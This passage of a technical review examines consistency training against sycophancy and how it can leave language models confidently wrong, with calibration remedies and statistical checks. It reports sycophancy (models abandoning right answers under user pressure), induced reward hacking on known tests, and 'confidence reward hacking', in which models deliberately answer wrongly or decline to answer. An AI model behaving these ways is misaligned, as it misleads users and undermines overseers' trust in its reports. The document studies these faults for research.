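| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

The methods reduced sycophancy about equally on the four Gemma models, mostly with little change in accuracy. Gemini was already less sycophantic, and its sycophancy fell less. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5-turbo instead of its own, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

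BCT and ACT seem to change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the two sets of activations, while ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. Irpan and colleagues noticed the models refused harmful requests in more varied ways after ACT than after BCT. They suggest that training on specific words may lower the entropy of a model's responses. If this also applies to factual answers, BCT would be more likely than ACT to increase confidence, but they did not test this.

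### On-policy consistency training

BCT records its target answers once, before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this makes models memorise the surface forms of the training data, generalise poorly and lose other abilities. In their alternative, the model being trained answers the prompt with the suggestion, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token of that answer as if the suggestion were absent. For token $y_t$, the quantity to reduce is

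$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy, $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with the suggestion and $x$ is the neutral prompt. If the model follows a suggestion that the copy would find unlikely without seeing it, $\delta_t$ is large and training makes that token less probable. The model keeps producing new answers as it changes, so it learns from its current mistakes.

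Han and colleagues compared this with BCT-style offline training on three models. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% |

In one example, a user cites "a leading expert" for the claim that saturated fat raises the risk of lung cancer. Both the untrained Qwen model and the one trained offline worked out the correct answer, high-dose β-carotene supplements, but then chose saturated fat. The model trained on-policy gave the correct answer.

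Offline training against sycophancy sometimes reduces a model's general capability. It lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about seven points of the original scores. But Irpan and colleagues found that offline training caused almost no loss of accuracy in most of their models.

Offline training reduced sycophancy in all three models on new questions with different suggestion phrases, so "memorise" is also too strong a word for these results. On-policy training also had an advantage in the comparison because it used four fresh answers per prompt, while offline training used one recorded answer per question.

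Neither method made the models much better at answering the questions themselves. Han and colleagues used each of the three wrong options as a suggestion, so their figures also show how often the models chose those options without any suggestion. Together, the wrong options made up about 18.6% of Qwen3-8B's neutral answers before training and 18.3% after on-policy training. For the other two models, the share was about 16% both times. About one neutral answer in six was therefore wrong both before and after training, and the training teaches the models to keep these wrong answers along with the right ones.

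### When the neutral answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 85% when a user asks for Australia's capital, but only 30% if the user adds "I think it's Canberra". If training succeeds completely, the model gives Sydney 85% in both cases. If the threshold for a confident answer is 80%, the model now gives a confident wrong answer to a user who has just told it the right one.

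Measurements on neutral questions would not show this change, because the model assigned Sydney 85% on those questions both before and after training. The new confident error appears only when the prompt contains a suggestion.

How certain the model becomes depends on the training target, as it does in training across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues sampled neutral answers from the model's probabilities, which on average pulls the model towards the level of doubt it has without the suggestion. Han and colleagues' offline version used the model's most probable response as a hard target, which pushes the model towards certainty. Their on-policy loss is lowest when the probabilities with and without the suggestion match, so it doesn't require more certainty than the model had at the start.

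Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods rely on the model behaving well on neutral prompts and could otherwise make it consistently unsafe. They removed training prompts on which the model behaved unsafely, but describe no filter for wrong factual answers. They say that an earlier method, unlike theirs, does not enforce consistency on questions the model gets wrong. Han and colleagues note that their method adds no new knowledge and that the original model's behaviour on the neutral prompt limits what the model can learn from training.

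If a model gets 30% of four-option questions wrong and the suggested option is random, about 7.5% of the training examples pair a correct suggestion with a wrong target answer. These examples directly teach the model to reject a user who is right. Irpan et al. and Han et al. avoid them by using only wrong suggestions, but a model could then learn that whatever the user suggests is probably wrong. Chua et al. chose random suggestions to prevent this.

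Whether ignoring suggestions helps overall depends on how often users are right. Let $a$ be the model's neutral accuracy, $y$ the chance that a wrong suggestion changes a right answer, $r$ the chance that a right suggestion corrects a wrong one, and $u$ the share of suggestions that are right. If training makes the model ignore every suggestion, accuracy changes by

$$(1-u)\,a\,y - u\,(1-a)\,r$$

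With $a$ at 70%, $y$ at 30% and $r$ at 60%, training raises accuracy if fewer than about 54% of suggestions are right. The gain is 21 points if all suggestions are wrong, as in the tests above, but accuracy falls by about 10 points if 80% are right.

### Tests with users who are right

None of these studies of BCT, ACT and on-policy training tested whether the trained model still accepts a correct suggestion. The closest evidence comes from other ways of training against sycophancy.

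Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured how often a model abandons a right answer when the user pushes a wrong one without evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a note that supports the right one. They trained four small models with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more probable than a rejected one. In the preferred response, the model kept a right answer under pressure.

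The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Giving in to pressure | Correcting errors after a reference note | Correcting errors when the user presents the note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| AQuA (numerical reasoning) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

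On EX-FEVER, the model became much better at resisting pressure but much worse at accepting evidence. On PopQA, it improved at both, so the trade-off is not inevitable. After training, three of the four models gave in less often on all four datasets. In 9 of these 12 model-dataset pairs, the model also became worse at correcting errors when the evidence was presented in at least one of the ways tested. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, gave in more often after training.

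Ma and colleagues trained the models to keep only right answers, but the models often kept wrong ones too. BCT doesn't separate right neutral answers from wrong ones, so it could plausibly make models keep wrong answers even more often. But the comparison is indirect because BCT uses a different training method and mostly short suggestions instead of evidence.

Ma and colleagues also trained models on both skills together. This reduced the problem, but each model still had at least one dataset on which the two skills did not improve together. Training them together also requires correct answers.

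*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested whether models accept corrections from a user who is right but hesitant. For 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly, a simulated user offered the correct answer and added "I am not sure". After supervised fine-tuning against sycophancy, the models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, raised acceptance to between 64.8% and 79.6%.

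The same pattern appears across models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position from a user and from a source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and the reliable source's 27%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Opus therefore looks far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also seldom changes its answer when it should.

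This trade-off may depend on how much a model can write before answering. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the errors a model corrects and the right answers it abandons, and finds that the balance depends on this limit. A developer should therefore test for both kinds of change at the reply length users will get.

### Models trained to misbehave

Africa and Mani studied the effect of consistency training on models that already have a fault. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 models with four kinds of fault, then applied seven consistency methods and measured each fault again.

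The sycophancy experiment used about 20 examples in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. At test time, the user gave a wrong answer, such as 8 for 48 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6. Before consistency training, the models agreed with such errors 77.6% of the time on average.

Two of the other faults were reward hacking, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples causes broader harmful behaviour. Africa and Mani induced emergent misalignment by training on risky financial advice. The table gives average changes in percentage points.

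| Method | Source of the training target | Sycophancy | Runs with less sycophancy | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Most probable of three sampled answers | +4.2 | 4 of 27 | −2.8 | 0.0 |
| Diverse decoding | A ranking model's choice of three answers | −1.7 | 11 of 26 | −27.7 | +0.2 |
| Multi-view consistency | Answers that match across formats | +4.2 | 6 of 27 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
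| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft | +7.8 | 6 of 27 | −11.6 | −5.3 |
| Self-rewarding | The model's answer with its own score | +6.0 | 7 of 27 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| BCT | Probabilities on the neutral prompt | +10.0 | 7 of 20 | −48.5 | −17.5 |
| ACT | Activations on the neutral prompt | +18.8 | 2 of 20 | −55.2 | −17.2 |

The averages cover models of up to 20 billion parameters, but the run counts for the first five methods also include the 70-billion-parameter models. Across all methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, reward hacking in 63% and emergent misalignment in 72%. The fourth fault, reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, fell in 50% of runs, the share expected by chance.

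The increase under ACT is unlikely to be due to chance, but 7 decreases in 20 runs is weak evidence about BCT. Results also varied widely between runs and between types of model. Across the five methods that generate answers as targets, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the version trained to follow instructions. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose by 23 points instead of falling.

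Africa and Mani attribute the conflict between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models whose answers to neutral prompts were usually sound, while Africa and Mani used models that were already sycophantic. This explanation seems incomplete, because the neutral prompt in Africa and Mani's example only asks for a greatest common divisor and includes no answer from the user for the model to agree with.

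Damage to the models' general abilities may be part of the reason. After BCT and ACT, the models averaged about 26% and 28% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although the paper's capability tables do not fully agree. A model that can no longer calculate a divisor can't correct a user who gets it wrong, and one that can barely write code may also stop exploiting tests. The large changes under BCT and ACT are therefore hard to attribute to consistency alone.

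### When selection increases a fault

Africa and Mani also prove a theorem about methods that generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. If answers with higher scores are at least as likely to have a fault as those with lower scores, selection can't make the fault less common, and usually makes it more common. If they are less likely to have the fault, selection has the opposite effect. Neither effect shrinks as the number of candidates increases.

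Nothing in the proof depends on the kind of fault, so it also applies to factual errors. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" with probability 70% and "Canberra" with 30%, and the score is the answer's probability. If the developer draws three answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it is Sydney unless all three are Canberra:

$$1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$$

Selection raises the chance of a wrong answer from 70% to 97.3%. If the same model is asked for Turkey's capital and answers "Ankara" with probability 70% and "Istanbul" with probability 30%, selection lowers that chance from 30% to 2.7%. The average error rate across both questions is 50% before and after selection, but the developer now trains the model towards near-certainty on each.

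Africa and Mani found that scores were only weakly related to faults in most cases, and that keeping a single answer changed reward hacking about as much as choosing from several. They concluded that selection is not the main cause of the changes. Training on the model's own outputs without selection explained much of the fall in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it did not increase sycophancy.

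For factual errors, a weak average relation between score and error would be less reassuring. In the example of the two capitals, half of the high-scoring answers and half of the low-scoring ones are wrong, so there is no relation on average, but selection still strengthens the error about Australia. A developer would need to check the relation for each question, which requires knowing the correct answers.

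The theorem describes the answers a developer selects for training, not the resulting model. It doesn't cover BCT and ACT, which don't involve selecting answers, so it can't explain the two largest increases in sycophancy.

The theorem carries over to factual errors more directly than the measured effects do. Africa and Mani deliberately created the behaviour they studied, and they counted how often it occurred rather than measuring how confident the models were. A model's factual errors also don't usually follow one simple rule such as "confirm what the user says".

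Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training affects sycophancy and reward hacking differently because it strengthens stable behaviour and weakens unstable behaviour. In two models of different sizes, responses varied widely when the models were reward hacking but were much more similar when they were sycophantic. If the explanation also holds for factual errors, a common misconception that a model repeats in almost every answer should be more likely to survive than an error that changes from sample to sample. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults before consistency training. For factual errors, that means first finding the questions the model consistently gets wrong and training it on the correct answers.

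## Comparing a model before and after training, and responding to a rise

Africa and Mani advise finding stable errors before training, which requires a set of questions with known answers. A developer can use the same kind of set to check whether consistency training has made a model more confident in its wrong answers, by comparing the original model with the trained one on each question.

### The procedure

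1. Choose the confidence measure, its exact prompt or sampling settings, and the threshold before training starts. Otherwise the developer could later pick whichever measure shows the smallest rise. As explained earlier, training should not directly raise the measure, and the original model should have some hesitant errors at the threshold.
2. Set aside questions with known answers, and write wordings of them that appear nowhere in training. This guards against measuring only what the training directly enforced. One unseen wording per question decides how the answer counts, and the others measure consistency.
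3. Measure the original model twice, with fresh random samples. The differences between the two runs show how many questions change category by chance.
4. Train the model and save checkpoints along the way.
5. Measure every checkpoint on the same questions with the same settings. Judging a run only by its best accuracy can hide a late collapse, and using new questions each time would mix changes in the model with changes in difficulty.
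6. Train a control model on the original model's own unselected outputs, and measure it in the same way. It shows how much of the change any further training would have caused.

The model has to make enough errors on the test set for the overconfidence rate to be precise. A model with 95% accuracy makes about 50 errors on 1,000 questions. With 50 errors, an overconfidence rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A developer with an accurate model therefore needs more questions or harder ones.

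*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* tracked training by drawing 32 answers to each held-out question every 25 steps and recording what share of the wrong ones had become more probable than under the original model. In the same experiments, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning lost much of their token-level entropy within the first 20 steps, so the first checkpoint should come before step 20.

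The control should start from the same model and use the same questions, number of examples, number of passes and sampling settings. It should differ only in its training answers, which are random samples, whether or not they match the majority. Sumit and colleagues found that repeated passes and truncated sampling can make a model more certain even without selection, so a control with different settings would be misleading. If confident errors rise from 90 to 110 in the control and from 90 to 210 in the trained model, the agreement target accounts for about 100 of the 120 extra errors.

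The best of ten checkpoints will look good partly by chance, so the developer should choose it using one set of labelled questions and report results on another. Results also vary between training runs, and measuring that variation requires more than one run. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* averages its main results over five runs.

### Following each question

Each answer is either right, hesitantly wrong or confidently wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, confident errors rose from 90 to 210 while accuracy rose from 70% to 72%. Suppose the questions moved between the categories like this:

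| Before training | Right after | Hesitantly wrong after | Confidently wrong after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 665 | 15 | 20 | 700 |
| Hesitantly wrong | 35 | 45 | 130 | 210 |
| Confidently wrong | 20 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| Total after | 720 | 70 | 210 | 1,000 |

In total, 150 questions became confidently wrong and 30 stopped being so, a net rise of 120.

The 20 questions whose answers went from right to confidently wrong are the worst cases, because users lose a correct answer and get no warning. The 130 whose answers went from hesitantly wrong to confidently wrong are examples of the failure that consistency training is most likely to cause. Accuracy changed only because 55 answers became right and 35 stopped being right.

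Someone should read a sample of the 150 new confident errors. Some may be correct answers that the scorer marked wrong, and the rest show what kind of mistake the training strengthened. If most of the real errors repeat well-known misconceptions, more training of the same kind is unlikely to help.

### Testing whether the rise is real

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two yes-or-no results for the same items. It uses only the questions that changed. If $b$ questions became confidently wrong and $c$ stopped being so, the statistic is

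$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(150-30)^2}{180} = 80$$

If training had no effect on confident errors, answers would move into and out of that category about equally often, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 80 rules out chance for practical purposes. The 95% interval for the rise in the confident-error rate is about 9.5 to 14.5 percentage points. The same test gives 20² ÷ 90, or 4.4, for the two-point gain in accuracy, so the evidence that the model became more accurate is much weaker than the evidence that it became confidently wrong more often.

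When few answers change, an exact calculation is safer. If eight answers become confidently wrong and two stop being so, a split at least that uneven would occur 11% of the time in a model that had not changed.

McNemar's test doesn't cover the overconfidence rate, because the rate is divided by the number of errors, which also changes with training. The developer can instead use a bootstrap, which means drawing 1,000 questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, computing the change in the rate, and doing this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval for the change. In the example, the rise from 30% to 75% has an interval of roughly 38 to 52 percentage points. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* reports before-and-after changes with a bootstrap, resampling within each test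 set so that every set keeps its weight.

If the developer scores several wordings of each question, each draw must take a whole question, with all its wordings and its results from before and after training, because wordings of one question are not independent evidence. Suppose 15 questions become confidently wrong and 8 stop being so, which gives a statistic of 2.1, well within chance. If the developer asks each question in ten wordings that all get the same answer, the counts become 150 and 80 and the statistic rises to 21, even though the extra wordings add no information.

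Consistency training makes this mistake worse because it makes the wordings more alike. If the results for $m$ wordings of a question have an average correlation of $r$, then $n$ questions carry about as much information as

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 questions and ten wordings, that is about 1,800 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 1,050 at 0.95. Resampling by wording would treat both as 10,000.

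### When a rise is acceptable

The four main numbers are easy to misread one at a time. Common combinations after training are:

| Accuracy | Consistency | Overconfidence rate | Confident-error rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Down | Training mostly removed hesitant errors |
| Level or up | Up | Up | Up | Training made existing errors firmer |
| Level | Up | Level | Level | Answers match across wordings without becoming surer |
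| Down | Up | Up or level | Up | Wrong majorities or collapse |
| Down | Up or down | Down | Down | The model may have given up on hard questions |

The first combination is usually acceptable, since users see fewer confident errors. The second requires judging how much harm the errors do. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring rule that can help. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. With $t$ at 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points.

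Suppose users act on confident answers and ignore the rest. The original model gave 470 confident right answers and 90 confident wrong ones, for a score of 470 − 4 × 90 = 110. The trained model gave 680 and 210, for a score of 680 − 4 × 210 = −160, so the training did harm. In the milder outcome considered earlier, with 700 confident right answers and 130 confident wrong ones, the score would be 700 − 4 × 130 = 180, and the rise in overconfidence would be worth accepting.

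The developer can find the break-even point without choosing $t$. Training added 210 confident right answers and 120 confident wrong ones, so it helps overall only if a confident error does less than 1.75 times as much harm as a confident right answer does good. That may hold for trivia but is unlikely to hold for reading X-rays. If people check the hesitant answers instead of ignoring them, the developer should also count the work saved by having 330 fewer answers to check.

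A developer can also set a limit in advance, such as a rise of at most two percentage points in the confident-error rate. The whole interval for the rise should then lie below that limit. Finding no significant rise on a small test set is not enough.

Calibration error can't replace these counts. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* warns that ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, and recommends positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. But the paper's own results show that positive calibration error has the same problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on competition mathematics from 46.4% to 57.4%. Computed from the model's stated confidence, ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372 and positive calibration error from 0.426 to 0.363. A model that states 95% confidence for every answer improves on both measures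 whenever it gets more answers right, while its overconfidence rate stays at 100%.

### Changing what training reinforces

If the rise is too large, the easiest response is to return to an earlier checkpoint. The next easiest is to train only on questions where the model's majority is strong, for example where at least 80% of samples agree. This removes many questions on which the model's answers vary, including those where the most common answer is wrong and training would make the model give it more often. Correct answers are needed only to choose a good cut-off. The drawback is that training no longer helps on questions where the most common answer is right but has a weak majority, which it could have made more reliable.

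The filter can't catch stable errors, because a model that always gives the wrong answer "Sydney" passes any test of agreement. In the GPQA audit described earlier, nearly half of the gpt-4.1 labels that passed this filter would have been false. Using few samples adds to the problem, since a wrong answer with a probability of 70% has a 38% chance of appearing at least eight times in ten samples. Where a program can test the answer, checking the votes with a tool, as Liao and colleagues did, can replace some wrong majority answers.

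With correct answers, a developer can reward agreement only where it is deserved. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, draw eight answers to each question and have a judge decide which are right and which pairs mean the same. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), gives each answer the reward

$$Q + \lambda\big[Q\hat p + (1-Q)(1-\hat p)\big]$$

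where $Q$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\hat p$ is the share of the other answers that match it, and $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Right answers earn more for matching one another, and wrong answers earn more for differing.

Suppose the model answers Sydney five times, Canberra twice and Melbourne once. With $\lambda$ at 1, each Canberra answer earns 1.14, the Melbourne answer earns 1.00 and each Sydney answer earns 0.43. A majority reward would have given each Sydney answer 1 and the others 0. When right answers are rare, however, the formula can briefly favour a lone mistake over the right answer. With $\lambda$ at 1.2, for example, Melbourne earns 1.20 and Canberra only 1.17. Yu and colleagues keep $\lambda$ low at first, when right answers are scarcest, but the problem can still occur on questions that stay hard throughout training.

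The calibration results are good. The table shows them for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, the training dataset, with confidence computed from the entropy of 16 sampled answers grouped by meaning.

| Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 0.295 | 0.705 |
| Reward for correctness only | 30.8% | 0.257 | 0.809 |
| CSR | 27.0% | 0.098 | 0.913 |

For each of three models, CSR also had lower ECE on three other datasets than the original and correctness-only versions. Because the training reward measures agreement, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other ways of computing confidence from the samples. CSR did best in 23 of 24 comparisons.

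The paper also reports a measure close to the confident-error rate: the share of all questions where the model is wrong and a user would accept its answer, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off. For Llama, this fell from 0.236 before training to 0.210 with CSR and 0.212 with the correctness-only reward. For Qwen, it fell from 0.276 to 0.260 with CSR and 0.271 with the correctness-only reward. Better calibration therefore reduced accepted errors only slightly more than training for correctness alone.

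The correctness term is essential. When Yu and colleagues trained on the agreement term alone, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples, because a model with few right answers gets the most reward by making all its wrong answers different. Judging answers takes the most compute. At evaluation, 120 of the 136 judgements per question compare pairs of answers. Replacing those comparisons with a simple test of word overlap changed average ECE by at most 0.01 but lowered AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15 for two models on web-search questions, whose answers are full sentences. All the tests used short factual answers and repeated samples of one wording of each question, so the effect on agreement across wordings is unknown.

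*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* leaves the reward for right answers alone and increases the penalty for some wrong ones. The method, called ACE, computes how much more probable an error has become since training began:

$$c = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It then multiplies the usual penalty by $1+\log(1+e^{c})$ at the default strength. An error whose probability has risen from 2% to 15% has a $c$ of about 2, which gives a multiplier of 3.1. The multiplier is 1.7 for an error whose probability hasn't changed, and barely above 1 for an error that has become 20 times less likely.

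For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark, ordinary reinforcement learning raised single-answer accuracy from 63.0% to 73.4% but lowered the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts from 93.5% to 91.3%. ACE raised both, to 74.2% and 94.3%. At every checkpoint, a smaller share of wrong answers had gained probability with ACE than with ordinary reinforcement learning. ACE adds almost no computation, since training already calculates both probabilities, but it needs correct answers to identify the errors.

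The experiments divide $c$ by answer length, which shrinks the differences between penalty multipliers. A 500-token answer with a total $c$ of 50, an enormous increase in probability, gets a multiplier of 1.74, compared with 1.69 for an unchanged error. Much of the benefit could therefore come from penalising all errors more heavily. A variant that gave unchanged errors only the usual penalty kept 1.8 of the 3.0 points gained at 32 attempts, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from targeting. A run that multiplied the penalty for every error by 1.7 would show how much.

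Neither ACE nor CSR can correct an error that appears in every sample. As with TTRL, the model gets no signal from a question when all its answers earn the same reward, and ACE's larger penalty doesn't change that. When the model's answers still vary, both methods can slow its convergence on a wrong one.

### Training the stated confidence

A model can learn to state low confidence in an answer even if it always gives that answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to reason about a question, answer it, assess their uncertainty and state a confidence $q$. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

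$$R = Q - (q-Q)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. A right answer at 95% confidence gets a reward of almost 1, a wrong answer at 30% gets −0.09, and a wrong answer at 95% gets −0.90. If all eight answers are the same wrong one, "Sydney", those with lower stated confidence still get a higher reward, so the model can learn from the difference.

The reward doesn't tempt the model to give bad answers. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward works out as

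$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second part is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right. That leaves $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so an honest model scores highest by giving that answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing necessary documents from some so that the model had reason to be unsure. Training with RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03 and accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% when the reward was for correctness alone. On six datasets outside the training domain, average ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the correctness reward. The improvement is large, but so is the remaining error, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in contradictory answers to the same question. In MIT EECS's announcement *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, Isha Puri, one of the lead authors, says of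 ordinary training, "The models become more capable and more overconfident at the same time."

RLCR's answers average 249 tokens instead of 92. Leaving out the written assessment of uncertainty reduced the average to 113, with an ECE of 0.09. A bigger limitation is that RLCR doesn't restore the disagreement between wordings that consistency training removed. It changes what the model reports about an answer, so it helps only users who see the stated confidence.

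Small changes to the reward can spoil it. Tan, Lin and colleagues study what they call confidence reward hacking, in which a model deliberately answers wrongly or declines to answer, with low confidence, because that pays better than trying. If the Brier term counts double, an honest model's expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. Giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by not trying. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA with two documents removed from each question:

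| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with the Brier term, as in RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled Brier term did proportionally more harm on harder questions, where $p$ is low. The same reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to zero on another. Some of the lost answers became "Unknown", which a user may prefer to a guess, but the model also stopped answering questions it could have got right. Its overconfidence rate would be very low, since nearly all its errors now have a stated confidence close to zero. This is the last combination in the table of outcomes, and only the fall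 in accuracy reveals the problem.

Even RLCR's reward may lower accuracy on difficult problems. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. Such a model can reduce its calibration error by making its high-confidence answers less probable, but those answers are also right more often. The paper's method, DCPO, therefore applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence.

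DCPO also uses a steadier target for the stated confidence. The target is a weighted average of the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of answers in its group that are right. If three of eight answers are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.69 for a right answer and 0.19 for a wrong one.

Over five sets of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached 60.8% accuracy with DCPO and 56.5% with RLCR, at nearly the same ECE (0.128 and 0.139). DCPO without the separation reached 57.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.258. However, the prompt explains part of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy. A model trained only for correctness scored 60.4% when asked only for an answer, but 57.4% when also asked for its confidence. RLCR scored about one point below that second figure, a loss similar to the one in the tests by Damani and colleagues. Several of the benchmarks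 have only 30 or 40 problems, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

Both RLCR and DCPO need a correct answer for every training question. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* describes a method that needs correct answers only to build a table converting agreement among the model's answers into accuracy. The researchers drew ten answers to each question, counted how many matched the most common one, and measured the model's accuracy at each level of agreement. They then fine-tuned the model to give its majority answer together with the measured accuracy for that level, plus a little random noise. Because the model is trained on its own majority answers, this is already a form of consistency training, with a confidence figure added.

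The conversion corrects overconfidence. Training GPT-4.1-mini to state its raw agreement instead gave an ECE of 0.31 on MMLU-Pro and 0.37 on GSM8K, compared with 0.05 and 0.04 with the conversion. Confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well either way. Accuracy rose by one point, with an interval that included zero.

The method's weakness is that it gives every unanimous answer the same target, right or wrong. If unanimous answers are right 70% of the time, the model learns to give a confidence of about 70% for all of them. At a threshold of 80%, the overconfidence rate then drops to zero, but so does the number of confident right answers, and the user still can't tell which answers are false. The conversion also depends on the kind of question. After training on three other datasets, ECE improved on medical and legal questions but worsened from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA,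 which tests common misconceptions.

A developer who uses this method should measure agreement on the original model, because after successful consistency training, agreement is ten out of ten on nearly every question, so the conversion table has only one useful row.

### Comparing answers with other models

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, another model may still disagree. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score that uses only the text of the answers, unlike the cross-model probe described earlier. They compute how similar a model's answers are to one another and how similar they are to the answers of other models of about the same size. The difference is

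$$U_{\text{other}} = \text{similarity to itself} - \text{similarity to the other models}$$

They add this to the model's disagreement with itself, which is one minus its self-similarity.

In this example, similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 for different cities. Before consistency training, the model answers Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and its disagreement with itself is 0.46. After training, it always answers Sydney, so this falls to zero. If the other models answer Sydney 40% of the time, the combined score is still 0.6, all of it from the comparison with those models. If the other models also always answer Sydney, the combined score is zero and the wrong answer looks certain.

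Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They used ten answers per question, either all from one model or two from each of the five. Including other models raised AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA and by smaller amounts on the other tasks. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the least internal disagreement, wrong answers differed from other models' answers clearly more than right ones did. This matters because some earlier methods consult a second model only when the first gives inconsistent answers, which a model trained for consistency rarely does.

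The practical gains are smaller than one would expect from the AUROC figures. When the models declined the 20% of questions with the most uncertain answers, accuracy on the rest rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA, but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak TruthfulQA results to the many valid ways of phrasing an answer, but misconceptions shared by several models could also contribute. They acknowledge that the score underestimates uncertainty when the models have similar training data. Computing the score in use doesn't require correct answers, but it does require running several models for as long as the system is in service.

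### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ most in whether they can do anything about an error that the model makes in every sample:

| Remedy | Correct answers needed | Effect on errors repeated in every sample | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only strong majorities | Only to choose the cut-off | Trains on them | Less help for hesitant right answers |
| CSR | For every training question | None | Judging pairs of answers, some accuracy |
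| ACE | For every training question | None | Very little |
| RLCR | For every training question | Can lower stated confidence | Longer answers |
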